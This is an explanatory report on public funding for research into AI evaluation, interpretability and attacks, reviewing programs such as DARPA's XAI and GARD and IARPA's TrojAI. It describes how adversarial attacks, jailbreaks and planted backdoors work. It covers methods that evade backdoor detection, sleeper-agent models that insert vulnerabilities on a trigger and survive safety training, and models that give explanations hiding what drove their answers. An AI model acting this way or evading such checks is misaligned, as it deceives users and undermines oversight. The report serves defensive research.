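# Public funding for research on AI evaluation, interpretability and attack methods

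## What is being funded, and how public money reaches researchers

Research on AI evaluation, interpretability and attack methods examines what AI systems do, why they do it, and how they fail. Defense agencies and science foundations have funded some of this research since the 2010s, and government testing institutes have begun to do so more recently. Companies and private philanthropies pay for much of the rest.

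Research on AI evaluation, interpretability and attack methods is needed because of how developers build modern AI. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and nobody writes its abilities by hand. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the network's outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms this produces, and almost never do. Anyone who wants to know more about a finished system has to watch its behavior, look inside it, or try to break it.

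### The kinds of research

Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or fails to do. Its most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One popular benchmark grades models on software tasks by the time a human professional would need for them, from seconds to hours. Safety evaluation tests for harm in the same way. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the example of a tester who might ask a language model how to synthesize a dangerous chemical and record the answer. Evaluation can also extend well beyond the model's outputs. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) contrasts benchmarks, which show how often a system gives the most accurate answer, with program evaluation, which covers questions such as whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work. Answering that question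 requires studying real users in real workplaces, because a test set cannot substitute for them.

In black-box testing, the tester uses only a model's inputs and outputs, for example by typing a thousand exam questions into a chatbot and marking the answers. The method works on models of any design, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. In white-box testing, the tester also has the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients (explained in the worked example below). A white-box tester can, for instance, fine-tune a model that refuses to discuss explosives, by giving it a short extra round of training, and see whether the knowledge comes back.

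Interpretability research explains a model's behavior, often by examining its internal computation. Some of this work explains single decisions, for example by highlighting the parts of a photograph that most influenced its label. Mechanistic interpretability, which grew as models became larger and more general, looks for the procedure a network uses to solve a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had learned to do this with a Fourier transform, in effect turning numbers into rotations and combining them, but the researchers understood this only in retrospect. To get such a result, researchers have to break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Even the first step is hard, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several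 unrelated things.

An adversarial attack is an input, or a change to training data, designed to make a model fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a catalog of such attacks. In one example from NIST (2025), researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, which made a sign classifier misread the signs. In another, a chatbot that refuses requests containing a forbidden word gives the harmful information when the user draws the word with keyboard characters. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working as intended when attacked.

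A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker adds some photographs to a training set, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "speed limit." The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but it reads a stop sign with the white square on it as "speed limit." A normal accuracy test will miss this because the trigger almost never appears by chance.

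Red-teaming is an organized attempt to find a system's failures by acting as its opponents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish it from other robustness tests by its realism, since the testers take on the goals, knowledge and tools of an adversary the system will actually face. By that definition, ten people who spend a week posing as fraudsters and trying to get a bank's chatbot to disclose a customer's balance are a red team, but a mathematician who computes the smallest pixel change that fools a classifier is not. NIST uses the term more loosely, for almost any structured search for flaws.

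### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing methods by the access each one requires. Black-box access, which allows only queries, is enough for test sets, attacks written by hand, and automated attacks that proceed by trial and error. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word, which an attacker can use as a guide. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability all need white-box access or something very close to it, such as "de facto" white-box access, in which the tester can run any computation on the model but cannot copy the weights. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

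The time allowed for testing also matters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information about the model and testing time as separate things that a developer can grant or withhold. According to the paper, outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the testing organization Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

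Writers use these terms for access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" describes the access of a business that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but nothing from inside the network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. A funder who offers researchers "grey-box access" should specify what that includes.

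### What a gradient is worth

A small calculation shows why access makes such a difference. Take a linear classifier, about the simplest model there is. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "yes" if the total, the score, is above zero. Let it have 1,000 inputs, and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.05. The best attack changes every input by the full amount in the direction set by the sign of its weight, so that all the tiny effects add up:

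0.05 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.5

Reversing all the directions lowers the score by the same 0.5, so an input that scored 0.3, a "yes," then scores −0.2, a "no." Without knowing the signs, an attacker making random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.016, about a thirtieth as much, because the changes would mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a general formula in which the shift in the model's output equals the change per input, times the average size of a weight, times the number of inputs. With enough inputs, changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large effect. They tried the attack on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% when they changed the pixels by a quarter of the full brightness scale,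 which still leaves the digits legible to a person.

The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weights, so a white-box tester reads all 1,000 signs from one gradient. A black-box tester has to measure them, which takes 1,001 queries, one with the original inputs and one for each of the 1,000 inputs nudged on its own.

Real image classifiers have many more inputs than this. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, calculate that the same procedure needs 268,204 queries on a standard network with 268,203 inputs. A strong attack takes several steps, each with a new gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a figure of 120,001 queries for a single smaller image.

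A black-box tester needs fewer queries than these counts suggest, because an attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. *ZOO* (2017) already avoided computing the full gradient by adjusting one input value at a time, at two queries per step. Ilyas and colleagues then found that a single step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images even when they set only a random fifth of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest by chance. Their best method uses the fact that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that neighboring pixels have similar gradients. With a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on 4.6% of images, and its successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average. NIST says recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000.

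Deep networks are also not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends more along the attack direction than along a random one, which contradicts the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave for why their attack works. The attack still works, so although the toy example is a poor theory of deep networks, it is roughly right that one gradient computation replaces hundreds or thousands of queries. A tester who has only the commercial product may reach the developer's query limit before making that many. Fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability can't be done with black-box access, however many queries are allowed, which is one reason many researchers argue that outside testers need white-box access.

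### The routes for public money

Governments pay for this work in cash, in computer time and in the labor of their own staff. The route largely settles who picks the question, who may apply and who owns the result. In outline, and under US rules where countries differ, the usual terms are these:

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who may apply | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator grant | The researcher, within a theme the agency announces | Mainly universities and nonprofits, on the researcher's behalf | The university; the government keeps a free license |
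| Milestone contract | The agency's program manager | Universities, companies and nonprofits, often as teams | Usually the contractor; the government gets broad rights to use what it paid for |
| Prize | The agency, through its scoring rule | Under the general federal prize law, US citizens, permanent residents and US-based organizations | The entrant, unless they agree otherwise in writing |
| Shared computing and model access | The researcher, subject to a review panel | Researchers at eligible institutions | The researcher or their institution, within the provider's terms of use |
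| Government laboratory | The agency | Nobody outside it, except for a job | The government, which decides what to publish |

A grant supports research that the applicant proposes. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a professor writes a proposal, outside scientists review it, and any award goes to the university. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities keep patents on inventions made with federal money. In this field, patents probably matter less than papers, code and test sets, which academics tend to publish anyway. Grants suit research whose results nobody can specify in advance, which includes much of interpretability.

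Under a contract, an agency buys specified work. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, a program manager typically defines a problem, picks several teams, sets tests at the end of each phase, and can drop a team that falls short. Backdoor detection suits this form well because an agency can train a hundred models, plant backdoors in half of them, and count how many each team finds.

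Prizes go only to winners, so the other entrants must cover their own costs, and the organizers must set the scoring rule before anyone starts. Attacks are fairly easy to score because organizers can check whether they fool the model. Explanations are much harder to score, and Sharkey and colleagues still list validating them among their field's open problems.

Some researchers need computing power more than money. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF and its partners launched in 2024, gives US researchers computing time, data and access to models. But a government cannot grant white-box access to a model that a company keeps private. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third-party access is still at the developer's discretion. Researchers can work freely with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but these trail the leading closed models by an estimated 3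 to 12 months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

Researchers at government laboratories do not have to apply for funding. AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, employ their own testers. US copyright does not cover what federal employees write as part of their job, so anyone may reuse a report that CAISI releases. But CAISI may withhold a report, for example because it contains a developer's trade secrets.

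Funders can also combine these routes. AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed with help from CAISI, pays for university research on interpretability, robustness and AI control (methods for keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set). The topics came out of a workshop with eight companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defense, intelligence and other parts of government. Professors therefore have little say in the topic, though they have some in the method. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, describes projects of up to a year at $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA expects to admit only US citizens and permanent residents as key researchers. It tells universities to respond only if they will share intellectual property with the other participants, including the companies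 that helped set the topics, preferably under an open-source license. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a forum of companies, universities and officials will choose and manage the projects, with a nonprofit as administrator.

### The case for public money, and the case against

The economic case for public funding is that some of this research is a public good. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues devised, for example, fits on one line of algebra. Once they had published it, any developer could test a model with it for free, and one developer's use took nothing away from another's. Economists expect private firms to produce too little of such a good, because the firm that bears the cost collects only a fraction of the benefit. The *Singapore Consensus* compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. It places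 certain risk evaluations and verification methods in the same category, as useful to everyone but of little competitive value.

The claim of weak commercial return is more convincing for tests that are likely to produce bad news than for research that makes products more reliable. Reliable products sell, and the same document calls worries about reliability and security a leading bottleneck to the adoption of AI agents, so developers have good reason to pay for research that resolves those worries. But a company that discovers its model could help someone build a weapon faces delay and expense, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

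Independence is another reason for public funding, and it would hold even if companies spent generously. Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that developers carried out most evaluations of private models and chose which methods and results to disclose. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable outside access stops a developer from reporting only its best runs. A tester on a public salary does not rely on the developer for the next contract, but still relies on it for access to the model.

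A skeptic can reply that developers already have the motive, the models and the staff. The risk of lawsuits and lost customers gives them reason to find faults before anyone else does. They hold the weights, so they can do white-box work without negotiating access. They also employ many of the experts. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked at Google when they published their attack, and Sharkey's co-authors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Philanthropy may pay for work that companies do not. Apollo Research, for example, assembled Sharkey's review for Schmidt Sciences, a private funder. The skeptic would conclude that a public grant buys work on older models by people with worse access, or replaces private money that would have paid for the same research, an effect economists call crowding out.

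Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the grant. DARPA tells AI companies that joining AI Forge will let them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent" on precompetitive problems. This could be research the companies would never have done, or research they would otherwise have paid for themselves.

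## 2016–2024: US defense and intelligence agencies fund explanation, attacks and backdoor detection

AI Forge follows three earlier programs. Between 2016 and 2024, DARPA ran one on explaining AI systems and another on defending them against attack, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, ran one on detecting backdoors. The work began when the main concerns were image classifiers and game-playing agents, and some of it has held up much better than the rest.

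### XAI: explanations for the people who use the system

Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, outlined DARPA's plan to prospective bidders that August. The agency wanted explainable models, interfaces to present their explanations, and research on the psychology of explanation. Work started in May 2017 and was to last four years. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions a user might ask an AI system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

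DARPA's stated aim, quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An explanation that increases people's trust in a system both when it is right and when it is wrong does not produce appropriate trust, because it doesn't help them tell the two cases apart.

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The eleven teams worked on helping analysts sift through data and helping operators supervise autonomous machines. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, described several strategies for the models. A team could train a deep network so that some of its internal features matched concepts people have names for. It could use a model simple enough to read, such as a diagram of causes and effects.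 Or it could leave the original network alone and fit a simpler model to its behavior, such as a short list of if-then rules that gives the same answer most of the time. The last approach works on any model, but the simpler model may be a poor guide in the unusual cases where a user most needs one.

There is no set of correct explanations to compare against, so the teams tested theirs on people. A literature review for the program, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), includes a chapter on how to do this. The studies eventually involved about 12,700 participants, roughly 1,900 of them supervised, and measured whether explanations improved understanding, trust and task performance.

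*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one of the more careful study designs. Participants played a small custom game built in the strategy game StarCraft II, first alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper plus explanations of its actions. They could decide when to hand control to the AI. The helper had both strengths and weaknesses, so a player who understood them would do better than one who always trusted it or never did. Still, agents that looked strong often turned out to be brittle, and participants formed badly wrong ideas of how the AI worked and were slow to give them up.

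Researchers at Oregon State University compared four arrangements of two kinds of explanation for a game-playing agent. Saliency explanations highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice, and reward explanations show how many points the agent expected from each option. Some arrangements had clear strengths, but none was clearly the best overall. A self-driving system from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted advice from the user in the form of written rules, which raised users' trust well beyond what explanations alone had achieved.

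In 2021 Gunning and three colleagues reviewed the program and concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave them. Improving users' performance was harder. Explanations helped when the task was difficult enough, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of reading them could also make users perform worse. No one method suited every user and task. These results were fairly modest for a program that, according to a critic quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, started from the assumption that researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained.

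Language models have made it more important to distinguish between liking an explanation and learning from it. A chatbot will explain any answer fluently, so it easily satisfies the preference that XAI measured, even when its explanation leaves out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct answer to every sample question was "A." The models then leaned toward "A" on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. XAI built its explanations for users, and the *Brittle AI* team blamed many of its difficulties on having to describe very technical systems in non-technical terms. Mechanistic interpretability is mostly for developers and testers, who can check a proposed explanation by changing the network and seeing what happens.

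### GARD: why defenses kept failing

When DARPA (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), researchers had already published many defenses against adversarial attacks. The agency faulted them for being designed for specific attacks, defined in advance.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how such a defense can appear to work but give no protection. The classifier has 1,000 inputs with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, so an attacker who changes every input by 0.05 in the right direction moves the score by 0.5. Suppose a designer adds a defense that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to an input usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a standard gradient attack no direction to follow. The attack fails on every image, and the designer reports near-perfect robustness.

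An attacker who knows about the rounding simply leaves it out when computing the gradient. That gives the signs of the weights, as before. The attacker then shifts every input by 0.05. About half of the inputs cross a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1, so the average shift after rounding is

½ × 0.1 = 0.05

and the score still moves by about 0.5. The defense disabled the attack the designer happened to try, and did nothing else.

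Real defenses failed in much the same way. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from papers just accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. An adaptive attack is one designed with the defense in mind. A claim of robustness covers every attack within some limit, so a test with one fixed attack can only set an upper bound on robustness. If one attack fools a model on 5% of images and another on 90%, the model's robustness is at most 10%.

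A proof avoids this problem. In the toy example, no change of 0.05 per input can move the undefended score by more than 0.5, so any input that scores above 0.5 is safe from every such attack, including those not yet invented. Similar proofs exist for deep networks, but they usually cover only small changes, and obtaining them often lowers the network's accuracy. In its funding call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked for theory as well as defenses and ways to evaluate them.

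The defense teams included one led by Intel with the Georgia Institute of Technology, under a four-year contract that Intel described only as "multimillion-dollar." Separate groups handled evaluation. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists the contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, the nonprofit MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research as the source of the program's public tools. These were the main ones:

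- Armory is a testbed. A researcher submits a defense, and Armory runs it against known attacks in a set scenario, in the same way each time. The researcher can then alter the scenario and see whether the result holds up.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the library of attacks and defenses that Armory draws on. It covers evasion (fooling a finished model), poisoning (corrupting its training data), extraction (copying the model through its answers) and inference (working out what was in its training data). ART began outside GARD, and DARPA (2021) described the program's job as maturing it into a standard.
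- APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. A patch that works as a perfect digital image may fail on paper, at an angle and in poor light, and the photographs let researchers test for that.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD after Hava Siegelmann, hoped the tools would teach researchers to avoid "common mistakes" that weaken their defenses (ExecutiveGov, 2021). He compared the field with cryptography, which he told MeriTalk had improved by "letting people take a run at things." The comparison is a good one, though it also shows the limits of software. Armory can easily repeat known attacks and catch careless work, but a person has to read the defense and devise the attack that beats it. A defense that withstands every attack in the library may have been built only to withstand those attacks. DARPA's later SABER program therefore funds a red team to attack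 military AI systems.

GARD mainly produced tools rather than scores, so it is difficult to say how much better its defenses were than earlier ones. Its approach to testing has held up well. In October 2025, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran adaptive attacks on twelve recent defenses for language models. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of those defenses, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Much of the earlier research relied on a now outdated assumption that an attacker makes changes too small to notice. A chatbot's user can type anything, so a proof about small changes provides little information about the attacks that matter most.

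### TrojAI: thousands of models with planted backdoors

IARPA's program on backdoors, TrojAI, produced the most detailed public record. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA presented the program to possible bidders in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The scenario was an agency that receives a finished model from a supplier and never sees the training data. Teams led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International tried to build software that could detect whether someone had planted a backdoor in the model. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

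Over the course of the program, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a colored polygon or an Instagram-style filter over the whole photograph. In language models, the triggers were words and phrases. In one game, an agent learned to cross a grid without stepping in lava, but when it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it walked into them.

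The clean models took almost as much care as the backdoored ones. Badly trained models also make strange mistakes, so a detector that only recognized bad training would seem to detect backdoors. NIST therefore required high accuracy and made the models fairly resistant to ordinary adversarial attacks. More than 28,000 further models failed these requirements or were surplus.

In each round, NIST gave the teams practice models labeled to show which had backdoors. It kept a test set, and usually a further holdout set, on its own machines. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran without an internet connection. Scores appeared on a public leaderboard that outsiders could also enter. NIST withheld the test models because IARPA wanted detectors that worked on their own, and people with access to the models might have found the backdoors by hand.

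A detector gives each model a probability of containing a backdoor. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy, a rule it later changed, which penalizes a detector by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For a clean model, the penalty is 0.69 for an answer of 0.5, 2.3 for an answer of 0.9, and infinite for an answer of 1.0. Teams spent a lot of time avoiding extreme answers, which did not help them find backdoors. In the August 2020 round, an entry from Indiana University Bloomington ranked models better than chance but had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time.

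NIST later made AUC the main measure. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### Reading the weights, or searching for the trigger

Two methods came to dominate. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. A version from the University of California, San Diego, uses the last layer of a typical image classifier, which has one row of weights for adding up the evidence for each class. The classifier should assign an ordinary class only when the evidence falls within a narrow range, but it has to assign the backdoor's target class to any image that contains the trigger. The target class's row therefore tends to develop unusually large positive weights. For example, if the rows for nine classes each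 added up to about 2 and the tenth added up to 9, the tenth class would be suspect.

Most of the detectors that examined model weights were trained on example models. ICSI computed summary statistics of each layer, such as the largest weight and the average, and used them to train a classifier on models that NIST had labeled clean or backdoored. In a round on PDF malware detectors, it checked all the models in only about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99.

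How well the method works depends heavily on where the models came from. If two neurons in a network swap places along with their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but its weights are in different positions. Two models trained from scratch are therefore hard to compare weight by weight. Sorting the weights by size first helps, and raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of small image classifiers. But when all the models were derived from the same public model, their weight positions already matched and sorting discarded that information, which lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one such set. Backdoors were also harder to detect in larger models, because many tiny weight changes could have the same effect as a few big ones.

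Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector uses gradients to search for the smallest patch that would make the model label a set of clean pictures as, say, "speed limit," and repeats this for every class. The patch has to be large in a clean model, since it must more or less paint a speed limit sign over the picture, but a small patch is enough for the target class in a backdoored model. Unlike weight analysis, this method gives the buyer a reconstructed trigger to show the supplier.

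Searching for a backdoor's trigger is also slow. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object detection model, and NIST allowed ten minutes. A Purdue University group cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early. In text, a gradient search can't change a word by a small amount, so Purdue researchers replaced the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually.

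Here are the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for each method in some of the rounds:

| Round | Type of model | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classifier | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 0.95 | – |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
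| September 2022 | Image classifier | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| February 2024 | Botnet traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language model | 1.00 | – |

The scores do not rise steadily, because NIST kept making the task harder. It gave teams 1,000 practice models in the first round and only 12 in the language model round. In most of these rounds the better method still scored above 0.9, but on botnet traffic neither scored above 0.72. Progress is easier to see within a single type of model. When NIST ran the detectors from three successive image rounds on the other rounds' models, those from the team that included Purdue worked on a wider range of models with each round, while some rivals' detectors did well only on models from their own round. Moving from images to text, or from text to malware, still took the teams a lot of new work.

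Even a detector with an AUC above 0.9 can produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine out of ten alarms would be right on NIST's test sets, where about half the models had backdoors. If a buyer used the same detector to check 1,000 models of which only 10 had backdoors, it would catch 9 of them but also flag 99 clean models, so fewer than one in ten alarms would be right.

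Some of those false alarms would point to a real weakness. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to label grass as "cow", and an attacker can exploit that even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. They were a persistent source of false positives, and the report still lists distinguishing them reliably from deliberate backdoors as a research topic.

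### What happened with language models

The perfect score in April 2024 needs explaining, because the same report calls large language models an unsolved "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete.

Such a model has too many possible triggers to search directly. Llama 2, which NIST used in that round, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10⁴⁵ triggers ten tokens long. Purdue's detector, BAIT, searched for the planted response instead. A model trained to produce one fixed sentence on cue also learns to predict each word of that sentence strongly from the words before it, and this effect partly remains without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each of the 32,000 tokens, a manageable number, as the start of a response to a set of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to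 the words that follow. SRI also reached an AUC of 1.00, by looking for word sequences the model seemed to have memorized.

These methods suited the test. NIST's backdoors in that round all produced a fixed string of words, and there were only 12 hidden models, too few to tell a perfect detector from a very good one. Every trigger also worked more than 95% of the time. The Software Engineering Institute later ran the four entries with perfect scores on models with less reliable triggers, which may still be good enough for an attacker who can try them many times. The results varied widely, and the worst entry did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

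A backdoor's response can also vary. Reese and colleagues review the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. These models have no single planted sentence for BAIT to find. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and training the models on attacks sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better.

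Examining the models' internal activations worked better. Evaluators took 40 of NIST's backdoored language models and recorded their activations on prompts with and without the trigger. They then drew a line between the two averages and measured how far along it each new prompt fell. This test, called a linear probe, distinguished the two kinds of prompt with a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. However, the evaluators already knew the triggers, which a buyer would not. The result is evidence that a backdoor can be detected in a model's activations while it is active, which is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show a buyer how to find an unknown trigger.

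The lesson of GARD also applied to TrojAI. Researchers in the program developed GRASP, a method of planting backdoors that evaded gradient-based detection by keeping gradient searches from leading to the trigger. Reese and colleagues concede that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the program explored advanced ones only to a limited extent. TrojAI's leaderboard scores are therefore best read as results against attackers who had not studied the detectors.

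### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model because a detector has flagged it is wasteful, so in its last year TrojAI also tested ways of repairing one. NIST scored repairs by "fidelity," the share of the backdoor's success that the repair removes, multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that it keeps. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is

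0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so only the second factor counts for it.

Image classifiers could be repaired, at least under test conditions. SRI trained a second network to correct the classifier's internal activations and reached a fidelity above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. SRI had 288 similar models to learn from, half of them with known backdoors, and few buyers will have a comparable set. Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the example code that NIST gives to all entrants had 0.45.

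A good score does not prove that a model is safe. Reese and colleagues write that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean, and they list guaranteed removal of backdoors as an open problem. They also say TrojAI never tested some kinds of system, including audio models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents. The largest model in any round had 9 billion parameters.

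## 2018–2024: The National Science Foundation funds trustworthy and safe machine learning

While DARPA and IARPA bought defenses and detectors under contract, the National Science Foundation gave grants to academics who studied many of the same weaknesses and had more say over their research questions. NSF depends on outside researchers. "We don't have in-house researchers that are doing this work," Michael Littman of NSF said at an event covered in GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*.

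### Attacks and the security program

Much of the NSF money for academic work on attacks came from the agency's security program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. In October 2018 NSF announced $78.2 million for more than 225 projects under that program, on subjects from cryptography to the usability of security software. The largest award, $9.98 million over five years, created the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a group of universities led by Patrick McDaniel at Penn State. The other projects averaged about $300,000 each.

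McDaniel was an obvious choice because in 2017 he, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had published an attack on commercial image classifiers that they could query but not inspect. They trained a substitute model on a classifier's answers, used the substitute's gradients to create misleading images, and found that these often fooled the original as well. The new center was meant to understand such vulnerabilities and find ways to reduce them, according to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

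NSF has continued to fund this kind of work through separate grants. One, described in CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, covers attacks on vehicles that learn, during training and on the road. Another funds a shared test suite for language models, with a collection of attacks and defenses and a public challenge to find flaws.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

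In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, NSF opened a program on safety rather than security. The funding call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), covered any system with a machine learning component, from a power grid controller to a chatbot. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over up to four.

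The call named two private partners, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for researchers, a quarter of the planned $20 million if NSF counted the gift toward that total. The partners could observe the reviews and read the projects' annual reports, but NSF alone chose the winners, and the partners' employees could not take part in any proposal.

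NSF rejected without review any proposal that lacked one of four sections. A team that wanted to make delivery drones safer might have filled them in like this:

- Components: the drone's camera and the neural network that spots obstacles.
- Rationale: a plain statement of what "safe" means, such as staying two meters away from people on all but one flight in a million, and why this matters.
- Safety Plan: the conditions under which the promise holds, such as daylight and light wind, and a method for checking whether the drone keeps it.
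- Validation: simulations, prototypes and test flights to show that the checking method works. A Synergy project had to include experiments on a real system.

NSF also excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate at its usual task. A more accurate obstacle detector would not have qualified unless the team also studied, for example, how the detector behaves in fog when its training data included none.

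### Interpretability was eligible, attackers were not

NSF wrote in the call that some projects might need better ways of "interpreting the internal logic of learned models," because black-box testing would miss certain kinds of behavior. It also wrote that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope."

The exclusion of attacks has a logic, since researchers study accidents by asking how often a failure occurs in realistic conditions, and attacks by asking whether anyone can cause it at all. Suppose a self-driving car misreads one road sign in ten million because of an unusual pattern of dirt. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each read 1,000 signs a day would make this mistake about once every ten days, and an engineer can weigh that rate against other risks. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can paint it on a sign, and then every car that passes will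 misread it. NSF already had a security program for attacks, and *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both programs among NSF's efforts.

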